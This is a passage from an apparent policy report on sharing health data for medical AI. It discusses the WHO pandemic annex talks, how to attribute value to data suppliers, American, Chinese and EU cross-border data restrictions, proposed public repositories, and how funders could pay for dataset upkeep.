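The main dispute is about when companies should commit themselves. Contracts under the influenza framework commit companies before an emergency, which shows why developing countries care about the timing. At the September talks, nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the opening wanted contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). A few days earlier, the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had warned that ideological polarisation over access to pathogens could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*).

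Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, gives a calmer account. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) says that delegates saw their positions getting closer but had not agreed on anything. They were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and sequence databases would take part, and whom an advisory group would report to. They were also discussing whether to leave out flu viruses, which already have their own framework.

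Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks in November. The November round also ended without a final text. The new target is the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November. There is still no agreed global system for sharing the benefits of any pathogen except flu.

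### Which of these could work for AI?

AI training makes it harder to work out who contributed what. Kakraba and colleagues ask whether poorer countries whose data improve a rich country's model by 20% should get 20% of the revenue, the computing power or the intellectual property. Answering that requires measuring the improvement, which depends on what data the model had already been trained on.

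Suppose a model is right 70% of the time without data from either of two countries, 78% with data from either one, and 80% with both. The country whose data are added first raises accuracy by eight points, and the other raises it by two. Using a method called the Shapley value, economists would average each country's contribution over the two possible orders and credit each with five points.

Measuring each supplier's contribution becomes impractical as the number of suppliers grows. If a thousand similar hospitals contribute data, removing any one of them makes no measurable difference to the model. A company could then value each hospital's data at nothing, even though it owes the whole improvement to the thousand together. The Shapley value would avoid this in principle, but the company would have to retrain the model on an enormous number of combinations of hospitals.

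Settlements like the Lacks family's are a poor fit for medical AI. HeLa cells are known to come from Henrietta Lacks, but nobody can show which patients a model learned a particular prediction from. Patients could try to sue as a group, but that failed in the Royal Free case.

A flat rate avoids tracing altogether, and the Cali Fund's low receipts do not show that the rate itself is a bad idea. But a flat rate on a company's entire revenue would be crude. A technology company with sales of $300 billion would owe $300 million at the Cali rate even if it had trained one small model on hospital records. Charging a percentage of what the medical product earns would be fairer. Companies can usually work out that amount for a tool that reads mammograms, but not for a general chatbot that also answers health questions.

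Giving companies a period of exclusive use works if they pay to add something new to the repository. A company could pay radiologists to label a million old scans, have sole use of the labels for nine months, and then share them with everyone through the repository. This would help with the shortage of reliable labels, and the repository's holder could check that the company had done the work. Exclusive use of the scans alone would mainly give one company an advantage over its rivals.

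Funding local laboratories, as in H3Africa, also avoids having to trace value. For AI, it would mean paying for computers and analysts where the data come from, and for tests of whether models work on local patients. Those who want Indigenous peoples or poorer countries to control their own data often favour federated analysis because it too requires skilled staff at each site. Those staff need funding that continues after the first project ends.

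The most promising benefit to offer hospitals that contribute data may be the resulting AI model. Giving a finished model to another hospital costs the developer little beyond the computing, whereas a donated vaccine dose is no longer available to anyone else. When Moorfields Eye Hospital gave DeepMind its eye scans, DeepMind agreed that the hospital could use any resulting tool that passed clinical trials for free for five years. Moorfields also kept the cleaned and labelled scans, which it could use in its own research whether or not the tool succeeded. A repository could ask for something similar on behalf of all the hospitals that contributed, including those in poorer countries. The developer would have to show that the model worked on those hospitals' patients, since free access would not help them if the model missed their disease.

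A data holder can insist on terms like these only while it controls something the developer needs. If anyone can download the files, the holder can only ask for a return, as the Cali Fund does. In a secure research environment, a developer needs permission to take out a model's weights. The holder could refuse to release them until the company agreed to the return, much as vaccine makers sign a contract before they receive a flu virus. This restriction makes the data less of a public good in the economists' sense, but it could spread the gains more widely than free downloads would.

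A holder that asks for more than others may also lose developers to them, so holders would do better to agree on common terms. The pandemic talks are the closest thing to a test of this. Ramakrishnan reports that in September negotiators asked the WHO's secretariat for a paper on how it might officially recognise sequence databases. If the annex requires those databases to identify their users and bind them to contracts, a company that trains a vaccine-design model on the sequences would owe something in return. But if an open database still offers the same sequences without a contract, the company could train its model on those and owe nothing.

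## Can a repository be global when governments restrict health data?

Several governments have been tightening limits on moving health data across borders, which makes it harder for data holders to agree on common terms for developers. The United States bars institutions in six countries from its main genetic databases. China requires official permission before foreigners can work with its people's genetic material, and the European Union lets personal data leave only under certain conditions. A repository can still serve many countries under these laws, but it cannot give researchers everywhere the same individual records.

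### The American bar on six countries

On 2 April 2025 NIH announced that institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela would lose access to its controlled-access databases two days later (*Implementation Update*, 2025). *Researchers from China and five other 'countries of concern' barred* (2025), a news report reposted by the University of Marburg, gives the number of databases as 21 and says that joint projects with collaborators in those countries also had to stop.

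NIH said it was protecting participants' data and cited a 2024 executive order on keeping Americans' data from "countries of concern". The ban depends on where a researcher's institution is, not on the researcher's nationality, so a Chinese citizen at a university in Ohio can still apply.

Evidence of harm to research is still anecdotal. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that Chinese scientists had heavily used a cancer statistics database that is now closed to them. Experts quoted in Yicai's *US Access Ban to Biomedical Data to Hinder Innovative Int'l Cooperation Projects* expected harm to joint work on genetics and cancer. The many Chinese applications to UK Biobank give some idea of the demand for such data. Researchers in the six countries can still download the summary results that NIH leaves open to everyone.

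The restrictions may soon reach further. A draft policy that NIH (2025) published in December would put more kinds of data under controlled access. It would also require other controlled-access repositories to restrict sharing with the same countries if they hold data from NIH-funded research. Moving a dataset from open to controlled access would therefore shut out the six countries and add paperwork for everyone else. The policy was still a draft when NIH released its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) in April.

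### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

The same presidential order led to a broader rule, which took effect on 8 April 2025 and applies to American companies, universities and individuals. It restricts deals that give one of the six countries, or a person or company tied to one, access to a large amount of data about Americans. The Department of Justice describes the restrictions as "effectively export controls" on its *Data Security* page.

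The Department of Justice's rule, *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025), sets the thresholds at more than 100 people for genomes, 1,000 for large-scale protein data or similar, and 10,000 for health data. These apply even to de-identified data, and a mixed dataset is subject to the lowest threshold for any data in it. A hospital's records on 9,000 patients would fall below the limit, but adding genomes for 150 of them would put the whole set above it.

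The rule covers sales and licences of data, and contracts with suppliers, employees and investors. It bans any of these that would give access to genomes or similar data above the threshold. A company that sells DNA tests, for example, may not let technicians living in China work on its database of customers' genomes. For health records, the rule bans sales and licences but allows the other contracts if the American side meets federal security requirements.

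The rule covers deals, so it matters whether anyone pays for the data. An American and a Chinese scientist who are writing a paper together may exchange genomes if neither side pays the other. An American who takes a grant from a Chinese university in return for the data breaks the rule, as does an organisation that sells a Chinese hospital a yearly membership of its database. A repository that charged approved researchers a fee, as UK Biobank does, would face a ban that a free one might avoid.

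The rule exempts work under a federal grant or contract, but this helps geneticists little because NIH has its own ban. COGR, an association of more than 220 American research universities and institutes, pointed out in comments on the draft that much research has no federal funding. Companies that make the permitted kinds of deal must also audit their compliance. In July 2026 lawyers were still explaining the coming deadlines to clients, as in *The Approaching Audit and Certification Deadlines Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026).

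### China's rules on genetic resources

China restricted its own data long before the American restrictions. It issued its first rules in 1998, after Chinese geneticists warned that foreign teams were collecting blood from rural families and that the country would lose the value of its genes. Regulations from 2019 and detailed rules in effect since July 2023 now govern "human genetic resources", meaning samples containing human genes and the genetic data from them. The stated aims are to protect public health, national security and the public interest.

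Foreign organisations, and Chinese ones under foreign control, may not collect or store these samples in China. They can do research on them only with a Chinese partner. This research generally needs government approval, but drug trials that send no samples abroad need only a notification. The Chinese partner must take a real part in the research and have access to all the data, and the two sides must share any patents. Before giving genetic data to a foreign organisation, the Chinese side must notify the government and give it a copy. Sharing sequence data on more than 500 people also requires a security review.

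These rules are partly a form of benefit sharing, since they guarantee Chinese scientists the research role and the patents that Kakraba and colleagues want for poorer countries. They also keep data out of international research. China Kadoorie Biobank, a study of about 512,000 Chinese adults run with the University of Oxford, lets outsiders apply for much of its data, but they can use its genetic data only by collaborating with the study's researchers.

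China has also penalized useful research. In 2015 its science ministry stopped an unapproved project that the sequencing company BGI and a Shanghai hospital were running with Oxford, and found that BGI had sent genetic data abroad online. BGI later identified the project as a study of depression in Chinese women, which had produced some of the first solid genetic links to the disorder.

Hospital records and scans fall outside the genetic rules, but China's general data law still applies to them. Under 2024 provisions, an organisation that sends sensitive personal data on 10,000 or more people abroad in a year generally needs a government security assessment. The American threshold for health records is almost the same.

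### European limits on transfers

EU data protection law allows personal data to leave the EU if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects them adequately, as it has for Japan and the United Kingdom. Otherwise the sender usually needs a contract that binds the recipient to European standards, and must check that the recipient's government cannot override the contract. The law's stated aim is for people to keep their rights when their data move abroad, and it does not name any country as an adversary.

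In practice, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) excludes organisations that cannot sign its standard contract for transferring data abroad. American federal agencies generally can't, because signing would subject them to foreign courts. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, Finland's public health institute stopped sending NIH data for a diabetes study that had run since the 1990s. European science academies reported in 2021 that such obstacles had affected more than 5,000 joint projects between NIH and European countries in 2019. The figure doesn't measure how many of those projects failed as a result.

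American companies can receive personal data from the EU more easily through the Data Privacy Framework. A company certifies that it follows the framework's principles, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces them, as Wilson Sonsini's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026) explains. Most universities cannot join because the FTC has little authority over non-profits. The EU's highest court struck down the framework's two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020.

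The framework became less secure on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. European law requires an independent authority to oversee data protection, so the ruling could make European courts more likely to overturn the framework, according to *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). A French politician's appeal against the framework was already pending. In August the European Commission was still studying the ruling, according to *EU Commission to study US court's Slaughter ruling* (Newman, 2026).

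The effect on hospitals and universities depends on a different body, the Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about American surveillance. The safeguards it enforces also support transfers under contract. An opinion piece, IAPP's *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* (2026), argues that the ruling leaves the review court intact. If so, losing the framework would inconvenience companies, but they could switch to contracts. If European judges decided that the review court had lost its independence too, a Danish hospital would also struggle to justify sending scans to a university in Boston.

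### What the restrictions protect and what they cost

The security case for restricting health data is strongest for genomes. Unlike a leaked password, a leaked genome can't be changed, and it reveals things about relatives who never agreed to share anything. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) warns that hostile governments could use sensitive data for blackmail and espionage, and that AI makes it easier to find targets in large datasets.

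Data use is also hard to police abroad. UK Biobank had to rely largely on Chinese hospitals' own accounts of the 2026 leak. Chinese law requires organisations to help the state's intelligence services, so a hospital that signed a data use agreement in good faith might be unable to keep it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, urged NIH to protect its genetic databases from Chinese efforts to steal and exploit the data (FDD, 2026).

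The public evidence is thinner than these warnings suggest. Most of the Justice Department's detailed examples concern location data, such as phone signals that journalists bought and used to follow people around military bases in Germany, and none involves a research repository. The department also had classified evidence, though it holds that the public evidence alone is enough. A hostile government could plausibly use a database of genomes and diagnoses in the same way, and the case for the NIH bar rests on that possibility.

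Scientists who oppose the restrictions worry first that studies will have too few patients. Suppose a disease affects one person in a million. The United States would have about 340 patients, the EU 450 and China 1,400. If one in ten were in a research database, the three would hold 34, 45 and 140 records. A study that needed 200 patients could go ahead only if all three took part.

Barring Chinese users from an American database excludes the scientists most likely to bring Chinese patients into a joint study, though it does not directly remove any patients from the database. If the countries in our earlier example split into two groups that refused to share with each other, each group would have to build its own $12 million dataset, which would cover fewer kinds of patient.

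One country's restrictions may also provoke restrictions by others. In March 2025 China responded to tariffs by barring the American company Illumina from selling gene-sequencing machines in its market. Although that dispute was about trade, it showed that China will use genomics as leverage. The United States has sought health data from countries that receive its aid, and in December 2025 a Kenyan court suspended the data-sharing part of one such agreement. Governments have less reason to share their own health data when the United States restricts access to its databases.

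A secure research environment would address part of the security concern, but using one does not affect whether the American rule covers a deal, because the rule counts viewing data through a cloud platform as access, whatever security measures are in place. This is reasonable for a government that fears spies, since someone could photograph a screen or memorise an official's diagnosis. It is harder to justify for a platform like OpenSAFELY, whose users never see individual records.

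### Attempts at common rules

In 2016 the OECD adopted a non-binding recommendation that governments set up national frameworks for using health data in the public interest, with safeguards, and remove barriers to cooperation across borders. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries and do not include China or India. Where asking patients is impracticable, the OECD encourages countries to create a clear legal basis for research without consent, and it lists Australia, Finland, France, Germany and the United Kingdom among those that have done so. These laws affect sharing between countries because a country that requires consent may hesitate to send records to one that doesn't.

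Transform Health, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, wants a common standard for health data governance in every country. Its *A critical moment for global action on health data governance* describes a five-year campaign for a resolution of the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states. The resolution would set out the legal provisions every country needs and protocols for sharing data across borders. The coalition has also drafted a model law for parliaments to adapt, and a set of principles that more than 170 organisations and governments have endorsed.

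The campaign got health data onto WHO's agenda for 2026, but without a proposal to vote on. Member states had suggested separate items on precision medicine, on governing data and AI, and on digital health systems. Officials combined them, and WHO's *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards* (2026) asked the Executive Board only to note the report and give guidance. Transform Health complained that the merger diluted the discussion, and by May it was asking governments to commit to adopting a resolution in May 2027 instead (Transform Health, 2026).

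The 2026 World Health Assembly adopted 13 resolutions, and WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly daily update* (2026) lists none on health data governance. The closest was a resolution on precision medicine, which uses genetic and other data to choose treatments. According to PAHO's *WHO advances precision medicine as a global health priority* (2026), the resolution commits countries to strengthening data protection and cooperating on data exchange. WHO is to produce a global strategy by 2029. Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* notes that none of the resolutions is binding and that the United States was absent for the first time.

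A model law would help most with restrictions like Europe's, which depend on how well the receiving country protects data. A country that adopted strong protections would have a better chance of the European Commission approving transfers to it. Better privacy law would do much less for a hospital in Shanghai that wants Americans' genomic data, because the American restrictions depend on which government the hospital answers to. China's approval system would also remain, since it is partly meant to keep control of health data as a national resource.

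### Three ways to work across borders

The simplest design is one central store, like the Protein Data Bank. Every contributing government would have to allow its data to leave the country and trust the host country not to shut out its researchers later. A host can do this quickly, as NIH did with two days' notice. An intergovernmental organisation such as EMBL would be a safer host because no single member government controls it, but contributors would still have to follow their own countries' export laws. A central store therefore suits data that do not describe identifiable people.

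Another design keeps the records in national stores and links the stores. The European Genome-phenome Archive, which holds controlled genetic data, has been moving towards this design since 2022. Countries including Finland, Germany and Spain run their own nodes, and a shared catalogue lets researchers find data in all of them.

Even with linked repositories, researchers must still apply to each country separately. If ten countries each approved 90% of projects, and decided independently, only 35% of projects would get approval from all ten. Under mutual recognition, one country's approval would count in the others. Governments would have to agree on how to vet researchers, what a secure platform must do, and who punishes a user who breaks the rules in another country. They would also have to prevent applicants from choosing the country with the least strict review. Even the European Health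 Data Space lets each country decide whether to accept another's permit.

Linked stores also need a legal basis for remote access. When someone in another country logs in to view personal data, European regulators generally treat this as a transfer, and the American rule counts it as access. Linked stores could work among countries that already trust each other's laws, but they would not give a Chinese hospital access to an American store.

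Federated analysis, in which only results leave each site, requires the least trust between governments. The Global Biobank Meta-analysis Initiative has combined genetic results from 23 biobanks on four continents, covering more than 2.2 million people. One of these biobanks, China Kadoorie Biobank, contributed results while its participants' genetic data stayed under Chinese control.

Governments would still have to let local staff run code written abroad, pay those staff, and agree on which results may leave the country. Averages are fairly easy to agree on, but AI models are harder. NIH's rule on generative models would prevent an American team from sending a model trained on controlled genetic data to Shanghai for further training. European regulators would probably want evidence that the model's weights were anonymous.

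| Design | What crosses borders | What governments must do | Where it fails now |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central store | Individual records | Allow export, and trust the host to keep access open | American, Chinese and European limits on personal data |
| Linked national stores | Remote access to records | Accept each other's approvals and punish each other's rule-breakers | American bars on six countries, and distrust of foreign vetting |
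| Federated analysis | Summary results or model weights | Allow foreign code, fund local staff and agree which results may leave | Training generative models on controlled data |

A repository could use all three at once. It could keep open data in one place, let researchers in countries with compatible laws work on each other's platforms, and exchange only results with everyone else. The last arrangement suits testing medical AI models well. A developer whose model contains no restricted data could send it to hospitals in Boston, Nairobi and Shanghai, and each hospital could run it on its own patients' data and report how often it was right. The developer would learn whether the model works outside the country where it was trained, and no patient's record would have to leave the hospital.

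## What would a public repository for medical AI look like, and who would pay?

The most detailed official design comes from the United States. In *Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets*, published in July, Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues (2026) set out how such a repository could work. Most of them work at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The US health department paid for the project, but the writers take sole responsibility for it and tell readers not to treat it as the department's position. They do not say who would run the repository or what it would cost.

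The repository would bring together existing datasets, which are now scattered across many websites. It would hold de-identified health records, mainly for AI that reads text such as doctors' notes, and some synthetic data.

### What a hospital would have to supply

Suppose a children's hospital in Arizona wants to contribute 40,000 discharge summaries. It would have to put them into a standard format, document how it removed identifiers, and estimate statistically how likely patients are to be re-identified. It would list the state privacy laws that apply and the extra protections it gives children. If some patients are Native American, it would report how it involved tribal leaders. It would also describe how patients consented and how they learned that their records would be used to train AI.

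The consent requirement could exclude most American hospital records, because hospitals can usually share de-identified records without asking patients, as the CHoRUS centres did. The Arizona hospital might have to report that it had not asked any patients, and Ryan and colleagues do not say whether that would disqualify it. If such hospitals were excluded, the repository would hold mostly volunteers' data, with gaps where patients had not signed consent forms. Otherwise, researchers would at least know how patients came to be in a dataset.

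The rule on tribal leaders also mainly requires disclosure. Contributors are supposed to follow the CARE principles, which give Indigenous peoples authority over their data. But the hospital only has to report how it engaged with the tribe, so it could describe a meeting where tribal leaders objected and still meet the requirement.

Each hospital would keep full ownership of its data and agree with the repository on how long it could hold the data. This should make hospitals more willing to contribute, and would give them a claim to the data if the repository's holder went bankrupt, as 23andMe did. But datasets would disappear as agreements expired, so researchers might be unable to check old results. Ryan and colleagues suggest rewarding contributors with co-authorship and chances to collaborate, which would benefit a hospital's researchers more than its patients.

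### Who could use the data

A governance committee would set the rules and could review requests for riskier data. Its members would include AI researchers, clinicians, patients and data contributors. Data stewards would check the quality of datasets and whether users followed the rules, and data custodians would run the computers and security. Including patients would improve on dbGaP, where only federal employees vote, but Ryan and colleagues do not say how many seats patients would have or who would appoint them.

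The committee would sort datasets into two tiers. Tier 1 would be open access for low-risk data. Tier 2 would cover sensitive data, such as records of rare diseases or text that could reveal which hospital it came from, and users would have to sign a data use agreement. NORC's companion report, which reviews 34 sources, adds that Tier 2 users would need to apply and pass a review. Its examples of Tier 1 data are aggregated statistics and datasets without sensitive details. Developers can do little with aggregated statistics, and doctors' notes are full of sensitive details, so most of the useful data would probably end up in Tier 2. Even Tier 1 users would have to take a course in responsible data use, so that tier would be closer to registered access than open access.

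Tier 2 allows downloads, so it has the same weakness as MIMIC. The committee would decide who qualified for them, and users would promise to report privacy problems, to keep the data only for a set time and not to pass it on. UK Biobank relied on similar promises before its 2026 leak, and many old copies are still unaccounted for. Ryan and colleagues published their design three months after that leak came to light, but they mention secure research environments only as something custodians would monitor "if applicable". NORC leaves the repository's owner to decide when data may leave and how to enforce the limits afterwards. This is probably the most important decision in the design for participants.

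The design covers trained models in even less detail. Nobody could use the datasets for clinical or regulatory decisions unless the resulting models had passed independent validation, which protects the patients a model is used on but not those whose notes it may have memorised. The ban on passing on data might not cover model weights. But Ryan and colleagues want the repository's agreements to match those of federal agencies, so it could adopt NIH's rule that generative models trained on controlled genomic data are derivatives of the data.

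An audit at least once a year would compare the repository's rules with current law, review its access logs and any violations, and publish the results. Someone would then read the logs regularly, which UK Biobank did not do until after its leak. But an annual review could find an improper download months too late. Ryan and colleagues also do not require an independent auditor, so the committee could review its own work, as the chair of UK Biobank's Access Committee did.

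The repository would be built around American law and records. Ryan and colleagues do not discuss whether researchers abroad could apply for Tier 2 data or whether foreign hospitals could contribute. Even if the repository worked well, it would do little about the lack of data from Africa and South Asia.

### A commons run by poorer countries

*From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* proposes a South-South Data Commons to fill those gaps. It would build on Medical Imaging Datasets for India (MIDAS), the programme that released the images of mouth lesions. The proposal has three parts.

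Under the first, countries would grade their datasets on a shared scale. MIDAS already scores datasets from 0 to 100 on representativeness, documentation, technical quality and governance, and converts the score into one of five grades, from Bronze to Diamond. An outside auditor checks each dataset before release. The mouth images earned Gold. A second dataset, of lesions in the membrane around the brain, was released in March 2025 and also earned Gold. Grades would help developers, who often cannot tell how a dataset was made. But a single grade can hide a serious weakness. If the four areas counted equally, a dataset that scored 100 on three of them and 40 on representativeness would still average 85.

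Under the second part, the institutions closest to the patients would keep the data and control consent and ethics approval. Accredited laboratories would test AI models on the data, and national websites would publish the grades and audit results. This resembles sending a model to hospitals in several countries and collecting only its scores. MIDAS has been more open. Anyone may use its mouth images for non-commercial purposes, and *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* reports that they were downloaded 738 times within a month of being added to India's national AI platform. The hospitals cannot take those copies back. For each dataset, the Commons would have to choose between wide use and local control.

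The third part would pay developers for results. An NHS award scheme did this by releasing its final payments only if a company's software met targets for accuracy and fairness on a national collection of COVID-19 chest scans. A similar scheme in India or Kenya would give companies a reason to make their models work on local patients. Under the proposal, companies that want these payments would also be expected to invest in expanding the test data. That would be a mistake, because a company could then help choose the data used to test its own software. Good scores would also show only that the software reads stored images correctly, not that patients do better.

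The Commons is still a proposal, from researchers whose institutions include those behind MIDAS. They recommend sharing data across borders under an arrangement like the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which European courts may now overturn.

### New datasets from an AI company's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that governs OpenAI, is already paying for new health datasets. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million in first grants on 15 September. They argue that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. Our ten countries faced this problem.

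About a third of the money, $40 million, is for the University of North Carolina (UNC), according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). Personalised cancer vaccines train a patient's immune system to attack targets on the surface of tumour cells. Developers usually predict those targets from the tumour's genes, because measuring them directly is difficult and expensive. UNC will measure the targets and the immune system's reaction in hundreds of tumours of several types.

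Two other grantees will work on drug development. OpenADMET will measure how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, and will run contests in which AI developers predict the results without seeing them. CTD Commons will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, including companies' correspondence with the FDA. Only a small fraction of this material appears in journals. If CTD Commons succeeds, it will make public data that companies now keep private, just as Berman and Burley want drug companies to share their protein structures.

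Mahajan and Trefethen want the data to be broadly accessible, with privacy protection where patients are involved. This is easy for OpenADMET, because its data describe molecules rather than patients. UNC has promised de-identified public data, but sequencing a tumour also reveals much of the patient's inherited DNA, which nobody can make anonymous. UNC could publish the measurements openly but would probably need to control access to the raw sequences. It is too early to judge the programme because most of the data do not exist yet.

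### A British grant for immune data

The British government is paying for a smaller addition to an existing repository, UK Biobank. Its Sovereign AI programme has given £1.57 million to IMU Biosciences, a start-up, to profile the immune cells in 80,000 of the biobank's blood samples. pharmaphorum's *UK Biobank partners with industry on 'most detailed' immune map* (2026) says the results will go back to UK Biobank "over time" for approved researchers to use. The partners hope to cover all 500,000 participants eventually.

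The grant comes to about £20 per sample, for more than 100 million measurements on each. IMU and its partners, which supply the laboratory equipment, are therefore probably paying much of the cost, and they may want something in return. The drug companies that helped pay for UK Biobank's genomes had a fixed period of early access, but "over time" sets no end date. Blood also runs out, unlike data, so any sample IMU uses up can't be measured with a better method in 2035.

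EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* (2026) reports that the study was due to begin in 2026 and that the partners have not said how many people the 80,000 samples came from. Researchers will not be able to use the results until UK Biobank's platform is fully open.

The money comes from a scheme for "strategic assets", whose first round was worth £9 million, according to GrantFinder's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Open to UK Organisations* (2026). DSIT's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, the science department's call for applications, says a larger programme of up to £160 million over four years is expected to follow if ministers approve it. The government-owned British Business Bank has also invested £5 million in IMU. The government therefore gains as an investor if IMU has exclusive use of the data for longer, although as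 a funder of research it should want them released quickly.

### Why upkeep is harder to fund

Grants like these mostly pay for producing data, as do the small grants that MICCAI, a medical imaging society, awards for preparing, labelling and releasing open datasets. In 2026 it funded eight of 38 proposals, according to *Open Data Micro-Grants 2026* (2026), and 22 of the 38 involved data from low- and middle-income countries. Someone also has to pay to store each dataset, correct its errors and answer users' questions for years afterwards.

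Suppose the ten countries' $12 million dataset costs $1.5 million a year to maintain. After eight years, they would have spent as much on upkeep as on building it. To cover the upkeep permanently, a donor would have to give an endowment of $37.5 million, assuming it earned 4% a year after inflation. That is more than three times what the dataset cost to build.

Funders get more credit for announcing a new dataset than for keeping an old one running. Research grants usually last a few years and reward new ideas, and free riding worsens the shortage of money for upkeep. Upkeep includes security. UK Biobank found the money to sequence genomes but put off checking exported files by hand.

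The Global Biodata Coalition, a group of research funders, is trying to solve this problem for biological databases. It has identified 52 that it considers fundamental to research worldwide, and its *Open Letter Campaign* warns that permanent open access to such data is "by no means guaranteed". Its *Why securing the sustainability of biodata resources has never been more important* says that changes in national politics have recently reduced and interrupted funding. For example, FlyBase, a database of fruit fly genes that geneticists have used since the 1990s, lost much of its funding in 2025, when the US government cancelled research grants to Harvard. It had to ask the laboratories that use it for donations.

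Farrell and Tosatto (2026), in *The missing link in FAIR data policy*, suggest that funders set aside a small, stable share of their research budgets, such as 1%, for core databases. A funder that spends £1 billion a year would contribute £10 million. Databases would not have to compete with new projects for this money, but they would still be affected by cuts to the whole budget.

The Global Biodata Coalition's *Working Cooperatively for Global Biodata Resource Sustainability* (2025) sets out nine principles for jointly funding databases. The coalition has considered pooled funding, services shared among several sites, and partnerships with companies, and it planned pilot projects for 2026. The EU has supported the coalition's secretariat, and the call for that funding on CORDIS, the EU's research website, describes the databases as a "fragile and vulnerable ecosystem". But a secretariat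 only helps funders coordinate, and the databases themselves still need money.

### What each funder can influence

| Source of money | Example | What could interrupt it | What the funder can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public budgets | dbGaP, Protein Data Bank | Elections, budget cuts, disputes with a host university | Who may use the data, and for what |
| User fees | UK Biobank's access charges | A fall in users, or a closure | Which customers the holder tries hardest to please |
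| Philanthropy | Wellcome, OpenAI Foundation | New priorities, or a fall in the donor's wealth | Which data get collected |
| Company consortia | Sequencing of UK Biobank's genomes | The end of the project | Which data get collected, and who sees them first |

Public money has the best record of paying for upkeep. Governments have supported the Protein Data Bank for decades, with separate data centres in the United States, Europe and Japan. If one lost its funding, the others would still have copies. Health records are harder to protect this way because the law often prevents a holder from keeping a copy abroad. Governments can also change the terms of access suddenly, as NIH did when it barred six countries.

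Pooling reduces the damage any one government can do by leaving, especially if governments pay similar shares. Suppose one government pays $1 million of the $1.5 million annual upkeep and five others pay $100,000 each. If the largest funder leaves, the other five have to triple their payments. If ten governments pay $150,000 each and one leaves, the others each have to pay less than $17,000 more. Poor countries couldn't afford an equal share, though, so a fair arrangement might still depend heavily on a few rich ones.

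Income from user fees depends less on politics. TAIR, a plant genetics database, switched to subscriptions in the 2010s after losing its main American grant, and has survived. But fees keep out the people who gained most from cheaper Landsat images. If NIH charged users what dbGaP costs to run, each request would cost about $1,700, a small sum for a drug company but a large one for a doctoral student in Nairobi. Fee income can also fall when a repository most needs money, as when UK Biobank waived storage charges during its closure.

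Companies will pay for data they want, and can pay a lot. They have less reason to fund old records, patient representatives or staff who refuse risky applications. Philanthropists can pay for work that has no commercial value, but they also stop funding projects, as Wellcome did with H3Africa.

The OpenAI Foundation is a philanthropy closely tied to a company. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, a note from its board chair, explains that OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation gave the foundation access to significant resources. The foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, partly towards a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and preparing society for AI. Its ability to keep paying may therefore depend on how well OpenAI does.

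The foundation could choose datasets that suit OpenAI's products. It will almost certainly fund data that are useful for AI, since that is the programme's purpose. But if the data are truly open, Google, Anthropic and university laboratories can use them too. OpenAI would have less of an advantage than the drug companies that helped pay for UK Biobank's genomes. Falcão's complaint that open data favour large companies still applies, because few hospitals could train a model to rival theirs.

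The conflict is more serious when the foundation pays for tests. OpenADMET will produce benchmarks and run contests, and OpenAI could enter a model in a contest that its own parent had funded. Keeping the answers secret from contestants helps if the foundation can't see them either. OpenADMET could go further by publishing its grant agreement and letting scientists with no ties to any AI company choose the test molecules. It would also need enough money from elsewhere to carry on if OpenAI did badly and the foundation lost interest.

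A repository can make funders share the cost of upkeep by setting conditions on the data it accepts. For example, it could refuse new datasets unless their funder also covered ten years of storage, security and staff. If that came to 15% of the cost of collecting the data, a grant the size of UNC's would need another $6 million. Some funders would object, and some useful datasets would go elsewhere. But it would be clear, before patients gave blood for a dataset, whether anyone was willing to maintain it.
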